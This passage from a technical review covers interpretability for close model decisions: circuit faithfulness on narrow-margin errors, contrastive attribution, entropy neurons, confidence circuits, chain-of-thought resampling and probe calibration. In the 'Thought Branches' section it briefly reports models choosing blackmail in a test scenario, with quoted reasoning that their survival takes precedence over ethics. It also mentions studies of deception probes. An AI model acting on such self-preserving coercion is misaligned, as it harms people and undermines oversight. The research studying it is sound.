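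One reversal was reported, when a circuit found on one sentence was applied to another. For a sentence beginning "The teachers the parent", GPT-2 gave the correct verb form 0.12 more probability than the incorrect one. The sentence's own circuit reduced this lead to 0.07, but a circuit found on a sentence about senators who watch television made the incorrect form more probable by 0.22. The teachers' circuit reduced the lead on the senators' sentence from 0.35 to 0.26 and did not change the answer. The error was also larger on the teachers' sentence (0.34 against 0.10), so the small margin was only part of the reason for the reversal.

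Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question and ran into the same instability. They measured the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three incorrect ones. On one marketing question, Llama-3.2-1B scored −0.04 with the original prompt and −0.16 with the altered one, but a circuit with 5,000 of the model's 386,713 connections scored 0.10, which makes the standard ratio 2.15. The circuit rated the correct option above the average of the others, while the full model rated it slightly below, though it wasn't necessarily the circuit's top choice.

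Their replacement score is 1 minus the ratio of the size of the circuit's error to the size of the full change, with that ratio capped at 1. The cap stops one prompt from dominating an average. The marketing question scores 0, which correctly marks the circuit as a failure. But a circuit that exaggerated a small lead would also score 0, so this score can't identify reversals either.

### How often circuits reproduce close decisions

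Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test in September 2026, comparing each circuit's answer with the model's. They gave GPT-2 small 100,000 sentences in which it had to choose between two names, and it chose wrongly in 884. They tested four circuits on all the errors and on 10,000 of the correct answers. Earlier researchers had worked out one of the circuits by hand, and the other three came from the automated methods ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning.

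Zhang and colleagues suspected that the model's errors had small margins, which would make them easier for a circuit to reverse. They therefore paired errors with correct answers that had similar margins (within 0.1 logits). The table shows how often each circuit chose the same name as the model when average activations replaced everything outside the circuit. The last column is the simple average of the two matched groups.

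| Circuit | All correct answers | Correct answers with matched margins | Errors with matched margins | Even mix of the matched groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked out by hand | 99.5% | 94.9% | 14.8% | 55% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 91.1% | 11.3% | 51% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 81.9% | 42.4% | 62% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 93.0% | 11.1% | 52% |

Agreement on correct answers fell for all four circuits after matching. It also fell with two other ways of replacing the missing activations, and in every test on a second task, completing Python documentation. These comparisons don't depend on the faithfulness ratio, so the division in that ratio can't explain the drop.

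The circuits also missed most of the model's narrow errors, choosing the correct name instead. On equal numbers of right and wrong answers, matched by margin, three of the four circuits predicted the model's choice barely better than a coin flip would. That mix is artificial, but it should be close to what happens very near a tie, where the model is about as likely to be wrong as right.

Small margins explained more of the failures on harder questions. For Llama-3.1-8B on the ARC-Challenge set of school science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections reproduced 80.0% of the model's correct answers, but only 46.7% of the correct answers with margins similar to those of the errors. It reproduced 54.9% of the errors, so at that size it was no worse on errors than on correct answers that were similarly close.

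Zhang and colleagues also looked for what the hand-made circuit for choosing names had left out. They added 63 attention-head outputs at particular word positions and tested the result on 26,000 new sentences. The larger circuit reproduced 75% of the model's errors, up from 14%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Circuits with random additions of similar structure typically reproduced 29% of errors. Biasing the original circuit towards the wrong name reproduced 20%, with the same drop in agreement on correct answers.

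Some of the missing influences came from the object being handed over. In sentences where the larger circuit had newly reproduced an error, the researchers replaced its internal information about the object, such as "bone", with information from the same sentence about a "snack". This restored the correct name in 107 of 137 cases, so the object had helped to decide the answer in these sentences. The object shouldn't affect who receives it, and in most sentences its influence is probably too small to matter, so a method that keeps only the connections that are most important on average is likely to drop the ones that carry this influence.

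Circuits can also fail when the margin is large. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searched for the inputs on which published circuits did worst. In one Python example, the full model predicted the correct argument name, "node", by a margin of more than 4 logits, but the circuit predicted "file". The test had replaced activations outside the circuit with those from a second prompt, and "file" appears only in that prompt. Because the full model's margin was large, the circuit must have been missing something important.

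### What averages hide

Most circuit studies report one faithfulness score for a whole set of prompts. Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the changes over all the prompts before dividing, which prevents a few tiny denominators from dominating the score but also gives close decisions very little weight. In the first example, the full changes were 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit gave 3.6 and 0.5. Both pairs add up to 4.1, so the combined faithfulness is 1, even though the circuit was wrong by 0.4 on each prompt. Averaging the two unfaithfulness scores instead gives 2.05, nearly all of it from the second prompt.

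*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the hand-made circuit for choosing names was faithful on average but not on many individual sentences. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, with several extreme outliers. The paper argues that a good circuit should have consistent scores, since otherwise researchers may have selected it partly because its very high scores offset its very low ones. This requirement is reasonable if the full changes are similar in size. Otherwise, the scores will vary even when the circuit's error is constant, because each score is a ratio to the full change.

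Ambiguous sentences are closer to the kind of input that might make a model uncertain. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studied garden-path sentences, which lead the reader towards an interpretation that later words may rule out. For the two kinds of sentence tested, circuits had faithfulness scores of 0.20 and 3.48 in Pythia, and 0.07 and 0.23 in Gemma-2-2B. Although these scores are far from 1, the circuits had captured something real, because changing the features that the researchers had identified reversed the models' behaviour as predicted, while random changes did not. A score such as 3.48 could result from a small denominator or from a circuit that leaves out the influences opposing the answer, and we can't tell which from the ratio alone.

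### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

Researchers also use faithfulness scores to choose between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the circuit with the better score also gives the model's own answer more often on new prompts. They ran four automated methods on four language tasks and compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from the same method. Their main faithfulness score was based on the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's. On the task with years, they counted any later year as correct instead of requiring the model's own answer.

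The faithfulness score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. In those pairs, the higher-ranked circuit was worse by only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average. The gap was sometimes much larger when the researchers replaced the missing activations with zeros instead of activations from other prompts. For one method, the average gap rose from 2.0 points to 11.8.

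Close decisions could contribute to this misranking. Geng and colleagues point out that a small change near a decision boundary can flip an answer, while a larger change elsewhere leaves it the same. For example, if one circuit moves the margin of a two-way decision from 0.1 to −0.1, and another moves the margin of a clearer decision from 4 to 2, the KL divergence is about 0.005 for the first and 0.073 for the second. By this score, the second circuit's error is almost 15 times as large, although only the first circuit changes the answer.

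Geng and colleagues propose a different cause. Replacing the activations outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit may score well because it handles those unusual inputs. They took 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the model's original activations outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, at least one restoration corrected the ranking, and the correction held on new prompts. They made up to 50 attempts per pair, so some successes may be due to chance.

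Altered inputs and close decisions could both contribute to the misranking, since a small disturbance is most likely to change the answer when the margin is small. Geng and colleagues didn't separate prompts by margin. Repeating the comparison without the closest decisions would show how much of the misranking those decisions cause.

### Variation with wording

The result for the teachers and senators suggests that it is risky for a reviewer to explain a disputed decision using a circuit that researchers found on similar prompts. Wu and colleagues also found that circuits often differ between wordings of a task. Their circuits for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small fell into two groups by sentence pattern, and the groups shared almost no connections. They argue that a single complete circuit for a task may not exist, because people can phrase a task in endless ways.

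But circuits with different connections may still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a single task, copying a sequence of tokens, while varying how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, yet the connections specific to one frequency group also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Extracting a circuit again under the same conditions also gave a different set of connections, so much of the difference came from the search method.

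Applying a circuit to another wording is therefore more informative than counting shared connections. Rai and colleagues tested this on 136 pairs of task variants, using three models with up to 8 billion parameters. The variants differed in sentence structure, complexity or subject matter. Both circuits worked on each other's variant in only 43 pairs, one worked in 86, and neither worked in 7. One task asked which object was in a given box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

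Mixing variants in one dataset can hide these differences. Rai and colleagues combined arithmetic problems with the questions about boxes and extracted one circuit from Llama-3.1-8B. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. Circuits found on each task alone scored only −0.17 and 0.12 on the other, so the combined circuit probably contained two separate mechanisms. A high score on a varied dataset therefore doesn't show which parts of the circuit produced a particular answer.

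Finding a circuit on the disputed prompt itself avoids relying on one found on other prompts, but the result is noisier. With 1,000 connections in GPT-2 small, Wu and Barez's circuits for single sentences recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while a circuit for the whole task recovered about 65%. A circuit found on a paraphrase sometimes explained the original prompt better than the prompt's own circuit did. By trying many candidate circuits and keeping the best, they recovered about 60% of the model's performance on general-knowledge questions with 1.3% of its connections.

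When the margin is small, paraphrasing a prompt could change the model's answer as well as its circuit, so researchers also need to check that the answer stayed the same. A circuit that explains why the model chose A for the paraphrase may not help explain why it chose B for the original.

These studies of wording show that circuits can fail to transfer, but none of them separates its results by margin, so they don't establish whether circuits transfer worse when the margin is small.

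### Which inputs the benchmarks include

Circuit researchers usually choose tasks the model does well. Rai and colleagues studied each model only on tasks where it was reasonably accurate, reasoning that a circuit is meaningful only for something the model does reliably. This choice is sensible for learning how a model performs a task, but it leaves out many of the inputs on which the model is unsure.

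Some studies also discard individual inputs. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf et al., 2025) studied how four language models detect mistakes in simple arithmetic, using only the pairs of prompts that the model classified correctly. The weakest model was right about 60% of the time, so this excluded roughly 40% of its pairs. The circuits reached 99% to 101% faithfulness with less than 0.1% of the connections, but those figures may not apply to problems that the models got wrong or nearly got wrong.

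The handling of examples the model gets wrong varies even within a single benchmark. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) has one track for comparing methods that find circuits and another for methods that locate a concept inside a model, such as the carried digit in an addition. The concept track drops every example where the model gets the original prompt or an altered one wrong. The circuit track has no stated filter for errors. Zhang and colleagues found that the model got between 4.9% and 41.1% of the training examples wrong in six of the circuit track's combinations of model and task.

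The circuit track therefore includes the errors, but its scores don't report them separately. Mueller and colleagues calculate the faithfulness ratio at each of ten circuit sizes and average the results. One of their two summary scores rewards circuits that improve performance on the task. The other penalises any departure from the full model, which makes it better suited to explaining close decisions, but it doesn't show whether the departures happened on those decisions.

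Keeping only the examples a model answers correctly is a particular problem when its top two answers are nearly tied. If the model is narrowly right about as often as it is narrowly wrong, this filter removes about half of the closest decisions, all of them errors. A circuit that always favours the correct answer then looks perfect on the remaining examples. Zhang and colleagues found this bias in circuits for choosing names, and testing only on correct answers can't reveal it.

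The filter still keeps correct answers with small margins. Researchers already calculate the margins, so they could report those answers separately without running new experiments. Many of the close or disputed decisions that people review have no agreed answer. These are harder to cover, because the benchmarks mostly measure the output as support for the correct answer minus support for an alternative.

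## How to explain a choice between competing answers

A language model given the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" might assign similar probabilities to "barking" and "walking". If "barking" is slightly more likely, a reviewer could ask why the model chose "barking", why it chose "barking" rather than "walking", or why it was unsure. A tool has to explain a different output quantity for each question, and a faithful answer to one can mislead as an answer to another.

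### Three questions about one prompt

The prompt comes from *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, in which Yin and Neubig (2022) found that standard attribution methods often give the most weight to the last word, here "from". That is reasonable, because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "from" supports "walking" just as much. The contributions in the table are invented to illustrate the problem. They are in logits and add up to the model's scores.

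| Word | Contribution to "barking" | Contribution to "walking" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| from | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| dog | 2.0 | 2.3 | −0.3 |
| stop | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| you | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 7.0 | 6.8 | 0.2 |

An explanation of "barking" alone lists "from", "dog" and "stop", in that order. It leaves out "you", which contributes nothing to "barking" but cuts the lead of "barking" over "walking" from 0.7 to 0.2. It also ranks "dog" second among the reasons for "barking", although "dog" helps "walking" more. The numbers in this explanation are correct, but they don't show why the model nearly answered "walking".

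| Question | Quantity to explain | Value | Most influential words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why "barking"? | Logit of "barking" | 7.0 | from, dog, stop |
| Why "barking" rather than "walking"? | Logit difference | 0.2 | stop, you, dog |
| Why was the model unsure? | Entropy over the two words | 0.99 bits | stop, you, dog |

The last two rows rank the words in the same order, although "stop" favours "barking" and "you" counts against it. Both words contribute to the uncertainty, because removing either one breaks the near-tie and lowers the entropy, by 0.10 bits for "stop" and 0.08 bits for "you".

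Gradient methods have trouble with the question about uncertainty. For a two-way choice with log-odds z, the gradient of the entropy (measured with natural logarithms) is

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p)$$

The gradient of entropy is zero at an exact tie, because entropy is at its maximum there. A gradient method would then give every word a score of zero, even though the model is at its most uncertain. Removing words one at a time avoids this problem.

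### Testing contrastive explanations

An explanation of why a model chose one answer instead of another is called contrastive. Yin and Neubig adapted three attribution methods to produce such explanations. The simplest erases one word at a time and subtracts the effect on the rival's score from the effect on the chosen answer's score:

$$S_i = \big[z_A(x) - z_A(x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[z_B(x) - z_B(x_{\neg i})\big]$$

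Here x is the full prompt, x with the subscript ¬i is the prompt without word i, and z is the score of answer A or B.

The tests used sentences in which a known word settles the grammar. In "Katherine can't help herself", for example, "Katherine" rules out "himself". For both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive explanations generally gave more weight to the deciding word than ordinary ones did. The ordinary explanations didn't always beat random scores. The advantage tended to be larger when the deciding word was further from the prediction, which fits the observation that ordinary methods favour the most recent word.

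This tests plausibility, since a model could reach the right pronoun in some other way. In a separate study, people guessed which of two easily confused words GPT-2 preferred, and contrastive explanations significantly improved their guesses. That is closer to what someone reviewing a close decision needs. But the grammar scores are averages over sentences, so they don't show whether the advantage of contrastive explanations grows as the margin between the two answers shrinks.

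Researchers can apply the same idea inside the network. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) traces the logit difference through the layers and assigns a share of it to each input token.

### More than two candidates

The logit difference cancels any component that raises both answers equally. This helps explain the choice between them, but it leaves out why both were ahead of the rest. Suppose the model gives "barking" 40%, "walking" 35% and "crying" 25%. A component that adds 1.0 to the logits of both "barking" and "walking" raises "barking" from 40% to 48% and lowers "crying" from 25% to 11%. The logit difference between "barking" and "walking" doesn't change, so the contrastive explanation gives this component a score of zero.

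One alternative is to compare the chosen answer with all the others together, using its log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p_A}{1-p_A} = z_A - \ln\sum_{k \neq A} e^{z_k}$$

This gives more weight to likelier rivals, but it merges them, so a reviewer can't tell whether a word counted against "walking" or "crying".

Some researchers instead subtract a plain average of the rivals' logits, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) does for a model choosing among several confidence ratings. An average works well for detecting whether an intervention disrupts a clear choice, but it can hide the effect of a close rival. For example, if "barking" has ten rivals and leads the closest, "walking", by 0.2, a component that adds 1.0 to the logit of "walking" alone puts "barking" behind by 0.8. The average rises by only 0.1, so the component's effect appears to be a tenth of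 its real size.

Contrasting the model's answer with each serious rival separately preserves the most information. If the contributions add up, as in the table, this also takes little extra work, because subtracting the "barking" and "walking" contrast from the "barking" and "crying" contrast gives the contrast between "walking" and "crying". Someone still has to decide which rivals are serious, and an open-ended question may have dozens.

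### Neurons that change only the confidence

Some components make a model more or less sure without favouring any answer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how one kind, called entropy neurons, does this.

A language model ends its computation with a list of numbers called the hidden state. It divides this list by a measure of the list's size, a step called normalisation, and then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix to get a logit for every token. An entropy neuron adds to the hidden state in directions that the matrix maps to almost zero. The addition barely affects the logits directly, but it makes the hidden state larger, so normalisation shrinks the rest of the hidden state more.

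Suppose the part of the hidden state that affects the logits has a length of 3, and an entropy neuron adds 4 at right angles to it. The total length becomes 5, so every logit shrinks to three-fifths of its size. The lead of "barking" over "walking" falls from 0.20 to 0.12. A lead of 3.0 over "sleeping" would fall to 1.8, so the odds would drop from about 20 to 1 to about 6 to 1. "Barking" is still the top answer, but the probability is spread over more words.

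Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism in GPT-2 Small by replacing a neuron's activation with its average value, once with normalisation working as usual and once with its scale held fixed. For 100 random neurons, the replacement had much the same effect on the model's predictions either way. For six entropy neurons, holding the scale fixed removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They also found entropy neurons in other models with up to 7 billion parameters.

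One of these neurons seems to lower the model's confidence when text repeats itself, which limits the loss if the repetition stops. A model can usually predict repeated text with great confidence, but this leads to a large loss when the text stops repeating. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 sequences of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. When they held the neuron at its average activation from the first half, the entropy of the model's predictions during the second half fell by up to 70%.

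Direct logit attribution, which multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix, would miss these neurons because it ignores the change in scale. Activation patching can detect them, but only if the researcher measures a suitable quantity, such as the entropy over the whole vocabulary. In the example, that entropy may change a lot, while the logit difference between "barking" and "walking" changes by just 0.08. Contrastive explanations are therefore poorly suited to explaining why a model was unsure.

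Stolfo and colleagues also identified token frequency neurons, which do affect contrasts because they raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. If "walking" is ten times as common as "barking", a neuron that adds 0.1 per unit of natural log frequency gives "walking" an extra 0.23, enough to overturn the 0.2 lead that "barking" had.

A September 2025 follow-up, *Context Copying Modulation* by Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, found that entropy neurons can occasionally affect the answer too. It gave models false statements to continue, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model could copy "Italy", use its own knowledge and say "France", or give some other answer. In Phi-1.5, averaging out 12 entropy neurons made the model switch to copying in 2.5% of the cases where it had given some other answer, compared with 0.3% for random sets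 of neurons. Only 0.4% of the answers based on its own knowledge switched to copying, compared with 0.2% for random sets. The overall effect was less distinct from chance in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B.

Rescaling all the logits by the same factor can't change their order, so these switches must come from the neurons' small direct effects or from fixed terms in the logits that normalisation doesn't rescale. The switches are probably most common where two answers were already close, but the published rates don't separate prompts by the margin between answers.

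It isn't clear that uncertainty changes the rest of the computation much. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* estimated the probability of the final answer at each layer, for five models and 12 datasets. The probabilities followed largely similar paths whether the final output was certain or uncertain, so a reviewer may not recognise an uncertain answer from the layer at which it emerges.

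### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Sparse autoencoders can also hide influences on a close choice. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features, which researchers can often interpret, but the sum never matches the original exactly. Suppose the features favour "walking" by 0.1 and the remainder favours "barking" by 0.3. The model predicts "barking" by a margin of 0.2, but an explanation based only on the features points to "walking". A remainder of this size, like the parts that a circuit omits, matters most when the margin is small.

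The size of this leftover error varies predictably from token to token. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear function of the original activation predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the size of the error. Larger autoencoders mostly did worst on the same tokens as smaller ones, so scaling up doesn't simply fix the hard cases.

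These measurements don't show whether the error grows with the model's uncertainty about the next token, and the question seems to be open. Researchers could test this by correlating the size of the error with next-token entropy, controlling for how rare each token is and where it appears in the text.

### Explaining an uncertainty estimate

Most attribution methods can explain any number that a model produces, including an estimate of its own uncertainty. Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, do this for models that predict a quantity, such as a wine's quality score. They give the network a second output that predicts the variance of the outcome around the main prediction, then apply a standard method such as SHAP to that output. This shows which features make the outcome hard to predict, and these can be quite different from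 the features that determine the prediction.

The test used synthetic data with 75 features, of which five controlled the amount of noise and the other 70 determined the average outcome. It compared explanations for the 200 test inputs with the highest predicted uncertainty, the 200 with the lowest and 200 random ones. It also compared the method with two existing ones, InfoSHAP and CLUE. InfoSHAP trains a separate model to predict the size of the errors and explains that model. CLUE looks for a similar input about which the original model would be more certain. The table gives the share of the total attribution that went to the five noise features.

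| Method | Most uncertain inputs | Random inputs | Least uncertain inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP on the variance | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients on the variance | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| InfoSHAP | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| CLUE | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

CLUE did hardly better than spreading the attribution evenly over all 75 features, which would give 0.07. It still ranked most of the noise features in its top five for the most uncertain inputs, but almost none for the others. None of these methods did clearly worse on uncertain inputs, and integrated gradients did much better on them. So a tool that explains uncertainty may be least reliable on inputs with little uncertainty.

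The shares come from averages over 200 explanations, which are more accurate than single explanations. For individual inputs in this kind of data, SHAP's top five features included 70% of the noise features on average. The best tool also depended on the data. Each image in one dataset contained a digit that set the average and another that set the noise. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes scores backwards through the network, put 94% of the attribution on the noise digit, compared with 54% for SHAP.

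The method covers only aleatoric uncertainty and suits a model with a separate variance output. A language model choosing between "barking" and "walking" has no such output, because the same logits determine both its answer and its entropy. *U-Space* (2026) offers one way around this by scoring each token of a model's reasoning for several categories of uncertainty, so a reviewer can see where each kind arises. Steering the model's activations along the directions for these categories can also make it more uncertain, which is evidence that the directions influence its output.

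A related problem affects explanations that come with a logical guarantee. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) studies the smallest sets of feature values that guarantee a decision whatever the other features are. For the bank's model, such a set might be a low income and two missed payments. The model refuses everyone who fits it, but its confidence might be 99% for some and 51% for others. In boosted trees, these sets often guaranteed much less confidence than the model had in the case being explained. Requiring a minimum confidence fixed this and made the explanations only slightly longer.

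### Circuits behind stated confidence

A model might score "barking" only slightly above the next-best answer and still output text stating that it is 90% sure. It generates the "90%" in a later step, so explaining that number is a separate task from explaining the margin between the answers.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, April 2026) looked for the circuits that inflate stated confidence in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The model first answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. For each confident wrong answer, the researchers made a second prompt that contained the correct answer instead. They measured the average logit of six high ratings (70 to 99) minus the average logit of six low ones (0 to 30), and kept the cases where inserting the correct answer sharply reduced this difference. They then scored connections in the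 model with EAP-IG, a form of attribution patching that averages gradients along a path.

Circuits of 2,000 to 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, were enough for 70% faithfulness. Cutting the top 3,000 connections removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings. Each model's ten most important components were largely the same across sets of questions, with at least eight in common, which suggests a general tendency to give high ratings rather than a separate assessment of each topic.

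Zhao and colleagues then altered those ten components while the model rated its answers. Steering subtracts a fraction of the average difference between the activations for wrong and correct answers. It reduced Qwen's expected calibration error from 0.49 to 0.11 on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known and well-known facts. Replacing the components' activations with an average reduced Llama's error from 0.57 to 0.02. Improvements were smaller on MMLU, a multiple-choice test: about 33% for Qwen and 57% for Llama.

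These results show that the components affect the rating, but a low calibration error doesn't mean the ratings became informative. A model that gets 20% of questions right and always gives a rating of 20% has a calibration error of zero, yet its ratings don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between rating and outcome, would be 0.16. Llama's Brier score was 0.161 at its lowest calibration error. Milder steering gave a better Brier score, 0.146, despite a higher calibration error of 0.06. Llama's lowest calibration error may therefore come largely from lowering all the ratings.

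Kumaran and colleagues found signs of a more careful assessment in a larger model, Gemma 3 27B. They took the model's internal state from just after a confident answer and copied it into the same position after an unconfident one. The model's stated confidence rose, although the question and answer hadn't changed. This position comes before the confidence rating, so the model had apparently already assessed the answer and stored the result. The stored information also predicted the rating better than the answer's token probabilities alone.

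Zhao and colleagues concluded that their circuit is largely insensitive to whether the answer is correct. The two findings are compatible, because Zhao and colleagues selected overconfident mistakes by small models, and a model could make a real assessment while also having a general bias towards high ratings. But a circuit for stated confidence doesn't explain what made "walking" a close second.

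### One chain of reasoning among many

Suppose a model reasons at length before completing the prompt, and 55 runs out of 100 end in "barking". Any one of those 55 chains of reasoning may make "barking" look inevitable. An explanation of one such chain would leave out whatever led the other 45 runs to a different answer.

The token that decides between answers can come early in a response. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) found single tokens after which GPT-3.5's confidence in a final answer suddenly went from low to high. The last answer in a chain of reasoning also isn't always the one the model reaches most often. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) restarted models from intermediate points in their reasoning and took the most common answer, which improved accuracy by up to 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems.

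Models also seem easier to influence at uncertain points. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found a clear correlation between a model's uncertainty at a token and how easily they could steer it by changing its activations. Saturation could explain part of this correlation, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability near 50% much further than one near 99%. Comparing the effects in log-odds would show whether something else also makes models easier to steer at uncertain tokens.

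In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should explain the full range of chains of thought a model could produce. They keep the text up to a chosen sentence, generate the rest many times, and compare the outcomes with and without that sentence. Because a model may reintroduce a deleted idea later, they also resample until the idea stays out.

An explanation based on a single chain of thought can be misleading. In a test scenario where models sometimes resort to blackmail, removing statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" hardly changed how often they chose blackmail, though someone reading one chain would naturally take such a statement as the motive. Sentences that set out a plan had more influence.

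Macar and colleagues studied close decisions about job applications, in which Qwen3-8B read a résumé and decided whether to offer an interview. They ran each prompt 100 times and selected eight on which the answer varied, with an average of 46% "yes". They then generated 500 chains for each and measured how the chance of a "yes" changed after each type of sentence. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified strongly favoured "no". A reviewer with only one chain could see such a sentence but couldn't tell how much it affected the answer.

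Resampling needs variation in the answers, so it is best suited to uncertain decisions, but these also require the most samples. With 100 runs, the standard error of an estimated "yes" rate is 5 percentage points when the true rate is 50%, but only 1 point when it is 99%. Measuring the influence of every sentence in a long chain of thought multiplies the number of runs needed.

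## How well probes work on inputs the model is unsure about

Probes are an attractive way to check doubtful answers because they need only the activations from a single run, whereas resampling a chain of thought hundreds of times is slow. Probes that estimate whether an answer is correct can become badly calibrated on hard questions, but some of the errors they miss most often are ones the model makes confidently.

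### What a reading of 0.5 means

A linear probe multiplies each number in the model's activation vector h by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and usually converts the total s into a reading q between 0 and 1:

$$s = w \cdot h + b, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Suppose a truth probe outputs 0.5 for "The city of Bissau is in Congo", an example from *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025). The model may be uncertain, perhaps because its training data rarely mentioned Bissau. Or the model's activations may clearly mark the statement as false, but the probe misses this because its weights were learned from a limited sample.

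The people labelling the data can also be uncertain, especially when a statement's truth depends on context. For example, "A tomato is a vegetable" is true in cooking but false in botany. If annotators split evenly over such statements, a well-fitted probe will output values near 0.5 for those statements, even if the model consistently treats them as true.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that without calibration, we can't distinguish the model's uncertainty from the probe's. Many probes output a distance from a boundary, and rescaling that distance to between 0 and 1 doesn't make it a probability. Training several probes on different samples would help a little, because any disagreement among them would show that part of the uncertainty is the probe's. But if they all gave 0.5, the model might be uncertain, or none of the probes might have found a usable direction.

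Readings near 0.5 are also the easiest to reverse. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested a truth probe trained on plain text on the same kind of statements in a chat format. The probe's direction still separated true from false statements, but the offset changed. A shift of −1 in the logit s would lower a reading of 0.99 only to 0.97, but would lower 0.50 to 0.27. How easily a reading reverses depends on how close it is to the probe's boundary, which may differ from how close the model is to changing its answer.

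How well a probe works on uncertain inputs also depends on what it is meant to detect. Some probes are meant to detect uncertainty itself, for example by predicting whether an answer is correct or how much repeated answers would differ in meaning. A truth or deception probe measures a different property, and an uncertain input may be unlike anything in the probe's training data. A model's activations could therefore clearly show that it is unsure about a claim while its truth probe gives a confident but meaningless reading.

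### Probes trained only on easy questions

Researchers often build probe datasets from clear cases. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of deception probes, needed questions on which the model had a definite belief that it could then contradict. The study asked the model each multiple-choice question ten times, kept only the questions with ten matching answers, and then used a hint to push the model towards a different answer. This is a sensible way to create clear examples of deception, but a question that the model answers the same way 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of passing the filter, and at 60% the chance is below 1%. The results therefore provide little evidence about deception when the model's belief is weak.

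Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, studied correctness probes trained on examples with almost no model uncertainty. They trained the probes on 1,000 easy science and common-sense questions, which all three of their models answered with over 90% accuracy. They tested the probes on GPQA, which contains very difficult science questions, and on the science and technology part of MMLU-Pro. Both tests are multiple choice, which helps to separate uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording (*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, 2025).

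To fix this, they made a copy of each model that was less certain about the easy questions, trained the probe on the copy's activations, and then used the probe on the original model. They made some copies with dropout, which randomly disables parts of the attention layers, and others with unlearning, which trains the model to do worse on chosen questions, here from the same easy science dataset. Neither method changes the original model's accuracy.

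Hager and colleagues mainly used the Brier score, here the average squared difference between the probe's reading and the outcome. They also reported expected calibration error and AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the results for probes that read the activations after the answer. Each arrow goes from the ordinary probe's result to that of the probe trained with dropout.

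| Test | Model | Model accuracy | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.247 | 0.494 → 0.227 | 0.551 → 0.179 | 0.685 → 0.624 |
| GPQA | Phi-4 | 0.551 | 0.396 → 0.292 | 0.399 → 0.237 | 0.591 → 0.574 |
| GPQA | Gemma-3-12B | 0.323 | 0.598 → 0.531 | 0.610 → 0.533 | 0.486 → 0.529 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.366 | 0.423 → 0.219 | 0.455 → 0.100 | 0.741 → 0.708 |
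| MMLU-Pro | Phi-4 | 0.680 | 0.265 → 0.206 | 0.261 → 0.086 | 0.683 → 0.655 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma-3-12B | 0.526 | 0.387 → 0.301 | 0.406 → 0.274 | 0.732 → 0.694 |

Dropout improved the Brier score in all six rows, and in 11 of 12 cases counting probes that read the activations before the answer. Unlearning improved it in 10 of the 12, and was far better than dropout for Gemma on GPQA (0.330). But the gains came mostly from better calibration. Dropout lowered the AUROC in half of the 12 cases, so it made the readings less overconfident without making the probe consistently better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

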